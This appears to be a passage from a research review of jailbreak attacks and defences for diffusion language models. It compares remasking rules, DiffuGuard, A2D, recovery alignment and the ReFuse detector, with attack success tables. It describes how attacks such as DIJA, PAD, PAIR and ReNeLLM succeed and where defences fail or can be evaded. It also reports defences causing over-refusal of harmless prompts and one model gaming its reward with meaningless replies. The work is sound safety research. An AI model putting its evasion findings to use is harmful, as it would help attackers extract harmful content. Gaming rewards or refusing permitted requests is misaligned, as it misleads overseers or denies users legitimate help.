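In the example above, with a complying candidate at 0.95 and a refusing one at 0.80, ordinary ranking always commits the complying word first. If the random weight is 0.3, the decoder commits the refusing word first when its random number exceeds the other by more than $0.7 \times 0.15 / 0.3 = 0.35$, which happens 21% of the time. This rises to 41% at a weight of 0.6 and 48% at 0.9. Randomness only changes which position the decoder commits, so it cannot put a refusing word at a position where the network's candidate is something else.

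Li and colleagues tried three starting weights. The table adds the two unmixed rules for comparison.

| Rule | LLaDA: WildJailbreak | LLaDA: GSM8K | Dream: WildJailbreak | Dream: GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low-confidence | 23.95% | 74.68% | 3.30% | 77.48% |
| Annealed from 0.3 | 21.00% | 71.65% | 2.35% | 76.35% |
| Annealed from 0.6 | 14.55% | 70.74% | 2.00% | 75.36% |
| Annealed from 0.9 | 13.35% | 67.25% | 1.85% | 72.10% |
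| Random at every step | 20.65% | 63.91% | 2.30% | 70.58% |

The last row is evidence against the theory. If randomness helps by giving refusals more chances, a fully random rule should do at least as well as one whose randomness starts at 0.9 and fades. On LLaDA, the fully random rule did 7.3 points worse. That is about six standard errors if there were 2,000 requests, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

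One possible explanation for the conflicting results is that randomness helps early and hurts late, perhaps because the model needs orderly later steps to build a proper refusal around an early refusing word. A further run partly supports this. When Li and colleagues held the random weight at 0.3 throughout, LLaDA scored 21.00% on WildJailbreak, the same as with the weight fading from 0.3, but its GSM8K accuracy was four points lower, at 67.55%. The late randomness reduced accuracy without changing safety, but it should have made the model less safe if it explained the bad result for full randomness. A schedule with orderly early steps and random late ones would test the idea, and so would a rerun of all the rules on the same requests.

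The ablation's AutoDAN score for LLaDA with annealing from 0.3 is probably a copying error. It is 16.73%, far below the 29.62% for full randomness, but the main results list 31.54% for the same defence and 16.73% for the defence combined with a safety reminder in the system prompt. The study's headline result, a fall in average attack success from 47.9% to 14.7%, also includes the reminder. Without it, the average fell to 27.8%.

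### Restored refusals or damaged text

A lower attack success rate could mean that random remasking preserves more refusals, or that it degrades the harmful answers. The scoring in these tests could not distinguish the two, because Li and colleagues instructed the judge, GPT-4o-mini, to count filler, irrelevant and deflecting text as safe if it contained no harmful detail. They did not publish refusal rates for each remasking rule, and their human review of a sample of replies covered the ordinary decoder and the complete defence but not random remasking.

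Comparing the losses on each task gives an indirect answer. On LLaDA, random remasking removed 14% of the successful WildJailbreak attacks and 14% of the correct GSM8K answers, so damage to the text could account for the whole effect. Annealing from 0.6 removed 39% of the successful attacks and 5% of the correct answers, and annealing from 0.9 removed 44% and 10%. General damage doesn't easily explain such uneven losses, so the annealed rule probably changes whether the model complies with some requests.

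The mathematics and attack tests may have used different configurations, although the comparison assumes they were similar. LLaDA's 74.68% is close to the 73.8% that Nie and colleagues measured with blocks of 32, and far from their 12.9% for low-confidence remasking without blocks. The attack tests used a single block of 128 tokens. If the mathematics test used smaller blocks, its accuracy figures don't show how much the rule damages text under the attack configuration.

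Wang and colleagues tested the idea more directly with a decoder that targets refusals instead of shuffling the order of all words. In the early steps, it checks the first positions of the reply for refusing tokens. It commits a refusing token if, for three steps in a row, the refusing tokens have enough combined probability, they outweigh the complying tokens by a set margin, and at least one is among the network's top candidates. Everything else follows the usual rule. They used Llama Guard 3 to judge the replies.

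| Benchmark | LLaDA, usual rule | LLaDA, early refusals | Dream, usual rule | Dream, early refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench | 28.75% | 23.25% | 10.00% | 5.25% |
| HarmBench with DIJA | 40.50% | 34.00% | 26.50% | 12.75% |
| StrongREJECT | 1.28% | 1.60% | 1.92% | 0.00% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 54.66% | 54.44% | 29.34% | 29.10% |

Mathematics performance barely changed under the new rule, so the safety gains are unlikely to come from damaged text. On HarmBench, the rule removed about half of Dream's failures but less than a fifth of LLaDA's. Less strict conditions might catch more, but as tested, most of LLaDA's harmful replies would have been harmful under either rule. Wang and colleagues also found that the refusal tokens were weaker in unsafe runs and faded sooner. On LLaDA, they stayed above the level seen on harmless prompts for an average of 7.41 consecutive steps in unsafe runs,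 against 21.28 in safe runs. In many unsafe runs, then, the network was already becoming less likely to refuse, so the remasking rule had less to discard.

*Adaptive Steering and Remasking for Safe Generation in Diffusion Language Models* (Lee, Han and Kim, 2026) independently tested the complete DiffuGuard defence, with mixed results. The tests used 128-token replies with blocks of 32 and 128 steps, two other models as judges, and attack success averaged over three attacks. On JailbreakBench requests, DiffuGuard lowered LLaDA's average from 41.4% to 33.5% but raised Dream's from 18.5% to 42.2%. On HarmBench and StrongREJECT, it also lowered attack success on LLaDA and roughly doubled it on Dream. One attack, which adds a fixed string to the prompt, never succeeded against Dream on JailbreakBench without the defence but succeeded 35.4% of the time with it.

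Part of the harm may come from the defence's second component, a repair step. It compares the network's internal state on the full prompt with its state on the plain request. If they differ enough, it masks most of the first block again and prevents the decoder from writing the same words in the same places. The comparison uses the prompt and not the reply, so the repair step can run when the model has already refused, and it then blocks the words of the refusal. Dream refuses most of these attacks, so it has the most refusals to lose. Nobody has tested this explanation, and Lee and colleagues' settings may just not have suited Dream.

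### How early words steer later ones

The second part of Li and colleagues' argument is that early token choices matter more than late ones, because committed tokens remain as context for the rest of decoding. They call this denoising-path dependence.

They tested this by writing words into LLaDA's reply. When they made replies to plain harmful requests open with an affirmative phrase, attack success rose by 76.9%. When they fixed "Sorry" at the first position in replies to disguised requests, it fell by 24.3%. They then varied the timing, forcing "Sorry" into the first position at step 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 of 64. Attack success fell more the earlier they did this, and their introduction reports an advantage of about 22.6% for intervening early rather than midway.

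These percentages are hard to interpret. LLaDA's attack success rate on WildJailbreak started at 23.95%, so it cannot have fallen by 24.3 points. If 24.3% is a proportion, the rate fell to about 18%, which is a modest effect for a reply that opens with an apology. Earlier is better however the percentages are read.

The timing test also changes how much text is already committed when "Sorry" is inserted. At two tokens per step, the decoder has committed nothing before step 1, 14 tokens before step 8 and 62 tokens before step 32. A late "Sorry" must therefore compete with a half-finished reply, and it may replace a word at the first position that the rest of the text already depends on. Wang and colleagues ran a milder version on 100 harmful requests, with the original and chat versions of both LLaDA and Dream. They committed "sorry" or "can't" at a chosen step only if the network already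 ranked it first at some masked position. Most of the benefit had gone after step 8 for the original models, which have had no instruction training, and by about steps 16 to 32 for the chat models.

The position of a refusal in the text matters as well as when it is committed. Wang and colleagues also wrote a refusal into the masked row of the original models before the first step. On LLaDA, attack success fell from 86.26% to 7.67% with the refusal at the start of the text, but only to 41.85% with it three-quarters of the way through. On Dream, it fell from 66.45% to 10.86% with the refusal at the start, but only to 60.38% with it in the later position. An early commitment can therefore have almost no effect if it sits late in the text. Low-confidence remasking with a single block can make its first commitments anywhere in the text, so the decoding rule partly determines both when and where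 tokens are committed.

All these experiments insert a word by hand, so they show that early words can steer a reply, but not that LLaDA's ordinary failures begin with the wrong early word.

### What correction can mean once a word is fixed

The evidence for path dependence conflicts with the idea that later steps correct early mistakes. The standard decoder never changes a committed token, so later steps can correct a mistake only by changing the network's predictions at positions that are still masked, so that a reply that starts by complying goes on to refuse.

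Lee and colleagues scored the harmfulness of each token in LLaDA's first block by how closely the network's internal state at that position matched a direction associated with harmful requests. They then tracked the tokens that scored above the harmless range when the decoder committed them. These tokens stayed fixed, but their scores could change as text filled in around them. In successful attacks, 80% of these risky tokens were still risky after 32 more steps and 72% after 96. In failed attacks, the shares were 64% and 60%. Later text therefore brought some scores down to the harmless range, but most of the tokens stayed risky even when the model ended up not complying.

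Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Why Jailbreaks Succeed in Diffusion Language Models*, measured the change in the remaining predictions directly. They chose 36 refusing tokens and 32 complying ones. At each masked position $i$ they added up the probability of each group, $P_{\text{ref},i}$ and $P_{\text{comp},i}$. Their safety energy gap adds the log ratios over the set $M_t$ of masked positions after $t$ steps, counting forwards from the fully masked row:

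$$
\Delta E_t = \sum_{i \in M_t} \log \frac{P_{\text{ref},i}}{P_{\text{comp},i}}
$$

A position where refusing tokens have a total probability of 0.06 and complying tokens 0.02 adds $\log 3$, or about 1.1, to the total. A positive total means that the unwritten part of the reply leans towards refusal. On this view, safety training creates two valleys, one of safe replies and one of harmful ones, with a ridge between them where the total is zero. An attack can start the reply near the ridge or push it over partway through.

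They committed one token per step for 128 steps at temperature 0, and averaged the gap over 400 HarmBench requests for each attack. The gap stayed positive until the end on plain requests, but under PAD and DIJA it began near zero and fell. They also used an attack from Yamabe and Sakuma that overwrites a half-finished reply, which requires control of the decoder. The gap partly recovered when they applied this attack at step 1, but did not recover when they applied it at step 8.

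This is the clearest available evidence of how much the standard decoder can correct. The remaining predictions moved partway back after one token out of 128 was disturbed, but not after eight were. The comparison with Li and colleagues' experiments has to be by tokens rather than steps, because their schedule commits eight tokens in four steps. Committing more tokens per step leaves fewer steps in which a reply can recover.

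Bach and colleagues explain the effect with a simple calculation. If a harmful word lowers the log ratio by the same amount $b$ at every masked position, it lowers the gap by $b$ times the number of masked positions. With 120 masked positions and $b = 0.05$, one word lowers the gap by 6. A word in a diffusion model influences unwritten text on both sides, rather than only the text after it as in an autoregressive model. The assumption of an equal effect at every position is too simple, though. Wang and colleagues found that an affirmative phrase at the opening was about three times as effective on LLaDA-8B-Instruct as the same phrase three-quarters of the way through.

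They also prove that a reply cannot move from one valley to the other without a large change in the network's predictions. Let the gap fall from at least $+\delta$ to at most $-\delta$ between times $t_1$ and $t_2$. Let $M$ be the largest number of masked positions in that period and $G$ a constant that measures how sensitive the log ratio is to changes in the probabilities. Then the total change, which they call kinetic energy, is at least

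$$
\frac{4\delta^2}{(t_2 - t_1)\, M\, G^2}
$$

Doubling the initial gap quadruples the minimum, and halving the time doubles it. But the minimum can be very small, because it shrinks as $G^2$ grows. Under the paper's definition, $G^2$ works out to the largest value of $1/P_{\text{ref},i} + 1/P_{\text{comp},i}$ at any position. If both probabilities are 0.25, this is 8, and if both are 0.01, it is 200. Most words in a reply are neither refusals nor signs of compliance, so small probabilities are normal, and a single such position weakens the guarantee for the whole reply. The theorem gives a reason to look for sudden changes when detecting attacks, but it is little help in judging how hard an attack is.

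Their detection results also bear on Li and colleagues' theory. Before any decoding, the ratio of refusing to complying probability on the fully masked row separated plain harmful requests from harmless ones well. In a random pair of one harmful and one harmless request, the harmful one had the higher ratio 86% of the time on LLaDA and 90% on Dream. (Another of their tables gives 94% and 96% for the same sets of requests.) These figures fell to 42% and 37% under PAD, and to 23% and 15% under DIJA, which is worse than guessing. So the network already leans towards refusing a plain harmful request before decoding starts. Under these two attacks that lean is mostly gone from the start, so a better remasking rule has few refusals to save. That would explain why random remasking did so little against them on LLaDA.

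### Decoders that can revise what they wrote

Early mistakes are permanent because of a design choice, not because diffusion requires it. *Fast and Fluent Diffusion Language Models via Convolutional Decoding and Rejective Fine-tuning* (2025) points out that people often expect every diffusion model to revise its output, as image generators do. Uniform diffusion, the alternative to masking, allows revision because a written token can turn back into noise.

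Researchers have since built several ways to revise text with masked models, mainly to improve accuracy or speed.

- *Revise, Don't Freeze* (2026) uses the fact that the network computes predictions for committed positions anyway, which the standard decoder ignores. Its sampler, D3IM, ranks all positions again at each step and keeps the most confident. A committed token survives only as long as the network still supports it.
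- *Stop the Flip-Flop* (2026) has the decoder recheck selected committed tokens at each step, and either replace them or return them to the mask.
- *Follow the Latent Roadmap* (2026) adds similar checking and revision to decoding with a confidence threshold.
- *When Should Diffusion Language Models Reconsider Their Commitments?* (2026) trains the model to edit its own text, using temporary errors as practice. Results got markedly worse when the training no longer taught the model to leave correct tokens alone.

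The last result matters for safety because a decoder that can undo a harmful word can also undo a refusal. In Wang and colleagues' unsafe runs, the refusing tokens faded within a few steps, so a decoder like D3IM that had committed one early would probably drop it again. The standard decoder would keep it, as it keeps early mistakes. Whether revision improves safety on balance would depend on whether the network favors refusing or complying once most of the reply is in place.

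The safety evidence comes from defences that reopen text when they detect a problem, such as DiffuGuard. Its repair step masks 90% of the first block by default, forbids the original words there, and takes eight extra steps to write replacements. With annealing but no repair, the PAD and DIJA attacks succeeded 90.00% and 98.08% of the time on LLaDA. With repair, the rates were 59.62% and 51.92%. On Dream, DIJA's success rate fell from 80.19% to 7.71%. These reductions are far larger than any produced by changing the remasking rule against the same attacks. They depend on the defender separating the plain request from whatever the attacker has wrapped around it, which a real operator often could not do.

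Li and colleagues also varied the share of the block that the repair step reopens:

| Model and attack | 75% reopened | 85% reopened | 95% reopened |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA, PAD | 88.08% | 79.23% | 30.77% |
| LLaDA, DIJA | 63.27% | 57.88% | 26.54% |
| Dream, PAD | 76.35% | 54.04% | 11.75% |
| Dream, DIJA | 22.50% | 14.62% | 4.05% |

On LLaDA, with a block of 128 tokens, reopening 75% leaves 32 committed tokens in place, and PAD then succeeded almost as often as with no repair. Reopening 95% leaves about six. This is strong evidence for path dependence in text the model produced under attack, with no words forced in by the experimenters. Some of the improvement may still come from damage to the text, since the decoder loses more of its preferred words as more tokens are reopened.

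Lee and colleagues use a small classifier to decide whether to reopen text. After the first block of 32 tokens, it estimates from the network's internal state whether the reply is unsafe. If so, the decoder masks the whole block and 80% of the prompt, then rewrites the block while the defence shifts the network's internal state towards refusal. On LLaDA with JailbreakBench requests, the success rate of the fixed-string attack fell from 32.7% to 0.7%, and that of DIJA from 85.5% to 63.4%. Dream's average over three attacks barely changed, from 18.5% to 17.3%. The defence also shifts the internal state during ordinary decoding, so these scores don't show how much the reopening contributed.

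Both defences push the rewritten text away from the original, either by banning words or by steering. Neither shows that a model would refuse if it could revise its own words without that push. Comparing D3IM or a similar sampler with the standard decoder on harmful requests, using the same model, number of steps and judge, would test this.

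## The view that safety can be made independent of the decoder

On another view, sensitivity to decoding settings is a fixable defect in how developers train or monitor the model. Once it is fixed, an operator could tune steps and blocks for speed without repeating the safety tests. Jeung, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *A2D*, and Yamabe and Sakuma try to remove the sensitivity by further training. Hazimeh, Abdelraheem and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Prompt*, leave the model unchanged and add a detector that determines whether to refuse before decoding starts.

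### What independence would require

A model's safety is independent of the decoder, over a stated range of configurations, if no configuration in that range raises the attack success rate by more than sampling error. Let $\mathcal{C}$ be the range and $c_0$ the configuration behind the published score. Then for every $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

$$
\text{ASR}(c) - \text{ASR}(c_0) \le z \cdot \text{SE}(c, c_0)
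$$

where SE is the standard error of the difference and $z$ is the number of standard errors allowed. A value of 2 is common for a single comparison. It should be higher when the range holds many configurations, because the worst of many noisy scores will look bad by chance.

A small test set makes this condition easy to pass. If the true rate is 10% under both configurations and each test uses 160 requests, the standard error of the difference is about 3.4 points, so a test of this size would often miss a real increase of 5 points. With 1,000 requests, the standard error is about 1.3 points. Running the same requests under every configuration makes the comparison more precise, because only the requests whose outcome changes affect the measured difference.

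Safety that doesn't depend on the decoder can still be poor. Hazimeh and colleagues found that ReNeLLM succeeded on every request against undefended LLaDA-8B-Instruct at all eight configurations they tried. This result meets the definition of independence, so a claim of independence is useful only if the attack success rate is also low.

### Training the model to stop at any position

Jeung and colleagues begin by measuring how far into generation safety training affects a model's predictions. They took 150 harmful requests with harmful replies, revealed each reply to the model token by token, and at each step compared the predictions of the safety-tuned LLaDA models with those of the original, untuned one. The predictions differed strongly in the earliest steps but soon became similar, whether the tokens appeared from left to right, in order of confidence or at random. This fits Wang and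 colleagues' finding that refusal signals are concentrated in early steps.

Ordinary refusal training shows the model a harmful request and teaches it to write an apology. A2D, short for "any-order, any-step defence", instead teaches the model to end the text wherever it finds itself in the middle of a harmful reply. Training takes a reply $y$, draws a masking rate between a small minimum and 1, and masks each token with that probability. The target at each masked position $i$ is

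$$
\text{target}_i =
\begin{cases}
\text{end-of-text token} & \text{if the reply is harmful}\\
y_i & \text{if the reply is safe}
\end{cases}
$$

If the masking rate is 0.3 and a harmful reply has 100 tokens, about 30 positions are masked, and the model learns to predict the end of the text at each of them despite the 70 or so harmful tokens around them. Because the masks fall at random and the rate varies, the model is trained to stop at every position and at every stage, from a fully masked reply to a nearly finished one. Training on safe replies as well keeps it from ending every reply early.

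Jeung and colleagues applied this training to LLaDA, LLaDA-1.5 and Dream, which already had some safety training. They tested the first 160 HarmBench requests, both unmodified and under four attacks, with 512-token replies. Average attack success fell from 60.2% to 6.8% on LLaDA, from 58.4% to 9.1% on LLaDA-1.5 and from 40.2% to 2.8% on Dream. Refusal training on the same dataset left LLaDA at 51.5%, so most of the reduction came from the new target. LLaDA's mathematics score fell from 41.4% to 40.6%, and its coding score rose from 32.6% to 35.0%.

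They then tested five decoding orders. "Confidence" is the usual low-confidence remasking, and "entropy" first commits the positions where the network's prediction is least spread out over different words. Each cell shows attack success without A2D, then with it.

| Order | LLaDA: PAIR | LLaDA: ReNeLLM | LLaDA: DIJA | Dream: PAIR | Dream: ReNeLLM | Dream: DIJA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | 71.3 / 22.5% | 51.9 / 18.8% | 81.3 / 1.3% | 19.4 / 4.4% | 49.4 / 7.5% | 87.5 / 0.0% |
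| Right to left | 76.9 / 8.8% | 54.4 / 7.5% | 79.4 / 0.6% | 0.6 / 0.0% | 0.0 / 0.0% | 85.0 / 0.0% |
| Confidence | 76.3 / 12.5% | 56.3 / 17.5% | 83.1 / 1.3% | 11.3 / 4.4% | 40.6 / 9.4% | 84.4 / 0.0% |
| Entropy | 75.0 / 9.4% | 53.1 / 12.5% | 84.4 / 0.6% | 18.8 / 3.8% | 50.0 / 6.9% | 80.6 / 0.0% |
| Random | 73.1 / 18.1% | 58.1 / 10.6% | 76.9 / 1.3% | 11.3 / 1.9% | 11.9 / 1.3% | 83.1 / 0.0% |

A2D meets the definition against DIJA over these five orders, since the scores differ by at most one request in 160. It doesn't meet it against PAIR on LLaDA, where the rate is 8.8% from right to left and 22.5% from left to right, a gap of about 3.4 standard errors. Undefended LLaDA's rate varied by less than six points across the same orders, which is within sampling error. A2D made LLaDA much safer under every order, but it also made LLaDA's PAIR score depend more on the order.

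Left to right is the least safe order under PAIR, and operators come close to it in practice because a decoder working in small blocks writes roughly from left to right. The 12.5% for the confidence order is a poor guide to safety in that setting. One possible reason for the difference is that text written from left to right stays in the reply even if a refusal begins later, while in other orders an end-of-text token committed near the front can remove harmful words after it. Nobody has tested this explanation.

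Jeung and colleagues explain that Dream, with or without A2D, mostly produced end-of-text tokens when it had to write from right to left. Its near-zero scores in that direction therefore aren't a sign of safety.

The "any-step" in A2D's name refers to the stage at which harmful text appears, not the number of denoising steps the operator sets. As evidence, the trained LLaDA-1.5 still predicted differently from the untuned model late in a harmful reply, and the trained models almost never filled the last gap in an otherwise complete harmful reply. The main experiments don't vary the step count. They vary reply length only for the PAIR attack on LLaDA-1.5, where the attack's success rate against A2D stayed low at every length. At 256 tokens, PAIR succeeded more often against a model with ordinary refusal training than against the untreated model.

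A2D produced no refusals on the harmless but alarming-sounding prompts in XSTest, a test for overcautious models. On 70 longer prompts of the same kind from another set, LLaDA's compliance fell from 55.7% to 47.1% with A2D, a drop of about six prompts.

### Training the model to recover

Unlike A2D, Yamabe and Sakuma's recovery alignment runs a decoder during training. It has the model finish replies that have already gone wrong and rewards it for finishing them safely.

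1. The method takes a harmful request and a harmful reply from BeaverTails, a public dataset of safe and unsafe answers that Jeung and colleagues also used.
2. It keeps a few tokens of the reply, as if the decoder had committed them by step $t$, and masks the rest.
3. The model completes the reply through the remaining denoising steps.
4. A separate reward model scores the result for safety and usefulness, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring replies more likely.

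The starting step rises during training, so the model learns on easy cases first. At update $s$ of $S$,

$$
t(s) = \left\lfloor t_{\min} + \frac{s}{S}\,(t_{\max} - t_{\min}) \right\rfloor
$$

With a range of 0 to 32, the method would plant about 16 tokens halfway through. When Yamabe and Sakuma set the maximum too high, the model learnt to earn reward with meaningless replies. Training on harmful requests alone made it refuse too much, so they added harmless requests.

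The main tests used JailbreakBench requests, GPT-4o as judge, and 128-token outputs generated in 128 steps with random remasking. Under that schedule, intervening at step $t$ leaves about $t$ harmful tokens in the row. The middle column shows results for a version trained with the same rewards but always from an empty row, which isolates the effect of practising recovery.

| Attack on LLaDA | Original | Rewards only | Recovery alignment |
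|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 1.7% | 0.0% |
| Harmful text planted at step 1 | 17.3% | 7.3% | 0.0% |
| Planted at step 8 | 68.7% | 49.0% | 3.0% |
| Planted at step 16 | 88.7% | 76.7% | 8.3% |
| Planted at step 32 | 96.7% | 92.3% | 50.7% |
| PAD | 67.3% | 40.7% | 1.0% |
| DIJA | 92.0% | 82.3% | 35.7% |
| PAIR | 44.3% | 26.3% | 10.0% |
| ReNeLLM | 92.7% | 75.7% | 72.3% |

Recovery practice accounts for most of the gain against planted text. At step 8, rewards alone lowered the rate by about 20 points, and recovery practice lowered it by another 46. The model still can't recover once a quarter of the reply is harmful. The practice also adds almost no protection against ReNeLLM. Yamabe and Sakuma attribute this to harm that isn't visible in the wording of the reply. For MMaDA, which had little safety to begin with, the rate was still 34.3% with text planted at step 16. General ability held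 up on average across eleven benchmarks (52.2% before, 52.6% after), although LLaDA's score on HumanEval programming fell from 22.0% to 17.1%.

The study tests independence from the decoder at five reply lengths, from 32 to 512 tokens, on three models, using one attack that plants text at several intervention steps. Reply length made little difference to the attack's success on the original LLaDA models, because it succeeded so often at every length. Without planted text, these models answered more harmful requests at 512 tokens than at shorter lengths. Yamabe and Sakuma suggest this may be because a long row of masks resembles a request for a long answer, and refusals are usually short.

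After training, the model was weakest at short reply lengths instead of long ones, and shorter replies failed after earlier interventions. A developer who tested only at the original model's worst length would therefore have missed the trained model's worst length. Part of this difference comes from attack strength, since 16 planted tokens fill an eighth of a 128-token reply and half of a 32-token one, but an operator who shortens replies also increases that share.

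The number of steps could matter in a similar way. With 32 steps instead of 128, the decoder commits about four tokens at a time, so one bad step would leave about four harmful tokens in place. If only the number of tokens matters, the trained LLaDA should recover, since it failed only 1.3% of the time with text planted at step 4 of 128. But its training and main tests both used small steps and random remasking, and recovery may be harder for a decoder that takes larger steps.

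### Reading the hidden states before decoding

Hazimeh and colleagues' detector, ReFuse, takes the decoder out of the decision. It runs the network on the prompt alone and then on the prompt followed by the full row of masks. In each run it averages the network's final internal states, over the prompt in one case and over the masked positions in the other. Two simple classifiers turn these averages into harmfulness scores between 0 and 1, $p_P$ for the prompt and $p_R$ for the masked reply. ReFuse combines them as

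$$
s = \lambda\, p_P + (1-\lambda)\, p_R
$$

and returns a fixed refusal if $s$ reaches a threshold $\tau$. Suppose $\lambda$ and $\tau$ are both 0.5. A disguised request that scores 0.25 on the prompt and 0.95 on the masked reply gets 0.60, and ReFuse rejects it, although the prompt score alone would have let it through. Hazimeh and colleagues trained the classifiers on 2,048 requests, half of them harmful, and chose the real $\lambda$ and $\tau$ on data held back from that set.

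The masked positions carry information that the prompt's own states lack. On LLaDA, DIJA succeeded 63.43% of the time with the prompt classifier alone and 6.29% with the reply classifier alone. PAIR showed the reverse pattern, succeeding 1.67% of the time with the prompt classifier and 30.00% with the reply classifier. The word probabilities that Bach and colleagues measured on the masked row failed to flag DIJA requests, so the internal states can evidently reflect harm that those probabilities don't. Among harmful requests that LLaDA went on to answer, the median reply score was 0.998.

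The main test covered plain HarmBench requests and eight attacks, with the safety classifier WildGuard as judge. The decoder generated 256 tokens in 128 steps with random remasking. Average attack success fell from 63.29% to 3.31% on LLaDA and from 61.05% to 3.99% on LLaDA-1.5.

Hazimeh and colleagues also tested DiffuGuard, the decoding defence from Li and colleagues, and measured 46.09% on LLaDA. This is a 27% reduction, compared with the 42% that Li and colleagues reported without the safety reminder. The two studies used different attacks and judges. The undefended model in Hazimeh and colleagues' test also already used random remasking, so the randomness that DiffuGuard adds could help less. Even so, some of DiffuGuard's published effect probably came from the original test conditions.

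### ReFuse across reply lengths and remasking rules

Hazimeh and colleagues repeated part of the test on LLaDA without retraining the classifiers, using four reply lengths and both remasking rules, for a total of eight configurations. Theirs is the only one of these three studies to vary two settings together. Each cell gives attack success without ReFuse and then with it.

| Requests | Rule | 64 tokens | 128 tokens | 256 tokens | 512 tokens |
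|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | Low-confidence | 0.56 / 0.00% | 8.89 / 0.56% | 16.11 / 1.11% | 43.33 / 3.33% |
| Plain | Random | 1.11 / 0.00% | 9.44 / 0.56% | 13.89 / 1.11% | 31.11 / 1.67% |
| PAIR | Low-confidence | 89.44 / 1.11% | 96.11 / 0.56% | 99.44 / 0.56% | 99.44 / 2.22% |
| PAIR | Random | 97.22 / 1.11% | 98.33 / 1.11% | 100.00 / 0.56% | 100.00 / 1.11% |
| DIJA | Low-confidence | 92.00 / 0.57% | 91.43 / 4.57% | 94.86 / 8.00% | 96.57 / 15.43% |
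| DIJA | Random | 98.29 / 1.14% | 95.98 / 3.45% | 97.14 / 8.57% | 96.00 / 16.57% |
| ReNeLLM | Low-confidence | 100.00 / 7.22% | 100.00 / 10.56% | 100.00 / 13.89% | 100.00 / 15.00% |
| ReNeLLM | Random | 100.00 / 7.78% | 100.00 / 12.22% | 100.00 / 14.44% | 100.00 / 12.78% |

The undefended scores measure sensitivity directly. Under low-confidence remasking, LLaDA complied with 1 of 180 plain requests at 64 tokens and 78 at 512. The judge may detect harm less reliably in short replies, but it flagged many of PAIR's 64-token replies, so this can't be the whole explanation. The remasking rule mattered much less than length, making a difference of 12 points (about 2.4 standard errors) at 512 tokens and hardly any at 64 or 128. Scores under attack vary little because the attacks succeed almost every time at any setting.

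ReFuse reduced every one of these scores, and for plain requests and PAIR it kept them at or below 3.33%. It still fails the definition on DIJA, where successful attacks with low-confidence remasking rose from 1 in 175 at 64 tokens to 27 in 175 at 512, a gap of more than five standard errors. Undefended LLaDA complied with over 91% of these requests at every length, so the increase must come from the detector missing more of them. Hazimeh and colleagues trained the reply classifier on rows of 256 masks, so a mismatch in length doesn't explain why it did best at 64. Averaging over a longer row may dilute the signal.

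For the settings that act after the first pass, ReFuse comes with a stronger guarantee than any sweep could give. At a given reply length, its verdict on a prompt is the same whatever the number of steps, the temperature or the remasking rule. Let $m(L)$ be the share of harmful requests it misses at reply length $L$. An attack succeeds only if the detector misses it and the model then complies, so for every such configuration $c$ with that length,

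$$
\text{ASR}(c) \le m(L)
$$

If a developer published $m(L)$ for each reply length, operators would have an upper limit on attack success for those requests, whatever number of steps they chose. Attack success can be far below this limit when the model itself often refuses. At 64 tokens, the undefended model complied with only one plain request, so ReFuse's score of zero there is little evidence about the detector. For ReNeLLM, which always succeeded without a defence, attack success and $m(L)$ should be nearly equal.

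### Where the detector falls short

ReFuse reduced the average attack success rate on Dream from 44.27% to 13.23%. ReNeLLM, which still succeeded 87.22% of the time, accounted for nearly three-quarters of the remaining average. The reply classifier caught none of the ReNeLLM attacks on Dream, so the combined score could add little.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker can see the detector's score. Hazimeh and colleagues gave PAIR that score as feedback and counted a harmful goal as achieved if any attempt evaded the detector and produced a harmful reply. After nine rounds, the success rate was 11.11%, compared with 0.56% for ordinary PAIR in the main test. They didn't try attacks that use the classifiers' gradients, which could well be stronger.

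With ReFuse, the models also refused more harmless requests. On XSTest, refusals rose from 12.22% to 15.56% on LLaDA, from 10.00% to 15.56% on LLaDA-1.5 and from 28.33% to 33.33% on Dream. Many of the new refusals were to questions about historical events. A more powerful classifier cut average attack success on LLaDA to 1.38%, but at its chosen threshold it refused 20.56% of the XSTest prompts.

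## The view that extra settings mostly add extra attempts

A model that samples its words can give a different reply on each run, so an attacker who tries a request under ten decoding settings also gets ten chances at a harmful reply. Some researchers think these extra chances explain most of the rise in attack success that others attribute to the settings themselves. Their argument comes from work on autoregressive models, but it also applies to any test that runs a diffusion model under several settings and counts an attack as successful if the model complies under any of them.

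### Forty-nine settings, eight replies each

Huang, Gupta and colleagues (2023), in *Catastrophic Jailbreak of Open-source LLMs via Exploiting Generation*, left harmful requests unchanged and varied only the temperature, top-k and top-p used in decoding. Top-k sampling draws each token from the k most probable, and top-p sampling draws it from the smallest group of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. The researchers drew eight replies at each of 49 settings, for a total of 392 per request. A scoring model picked the reply that looked most harmful, and a separate judge evaluated it. On Llama 2 13B Chat, an autoregressive model, attack success reached 89%, compared with 31% for GCG.

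Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, object that these two figures measure different things. Huang and colleagues ran GCG for 500 steps but judged only one reply per request, generated from GCG's final prompt under a single setting. Their own method got 392 attempts per request. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest that a fairer comparison would also give GCG 392 attempts, using 392 of the 500 prompts it produced.

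### How attempts add up

Suppose that a request succeeds with probability $p$ on each attempt and that the attempts are independent. All $K$ attempts fail with probability $(1-p)^K$, so the best-of-K score for that request is

$$
1 - (1-p)^K
$$

A request that succeeds on 1% of attempts has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 attempts. Huang and colleagues' method could therefore succeed on almost any request unless the model refuses it nearly every time.

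The score for a whole test set is the average of this expression over the requests, so it depends on both the mean chance and how the chances vary between requests. The table shows three test sets with the same single-attempt score of 20%.

| How success is spread over the requests | 1 attempt | 5 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request succeeds 20% of the time | 20% | 67% | 100% |
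| Half succeed 40% of the time, half never | 20% | 46% | 50% |
| A fifth always succeed, the rest never | 20% | 20% | 20% |

The expression $1-(1-p)^K$ rises more and more slowly as $p$ increases, so for a given mean $\bar{p}$ the best-of-K score is highest when all requests are equally likely to succeed and lowest when each one either always succeeds or always fails. The score must therefore lie between $\bar{p}$ and $1-(1-\bar{p})^K$. With a mean of 20% and five attempts, the range is 20% to 67%, so a single-attempt score is a poor guide to how a model would stand up to a persistent attacker.

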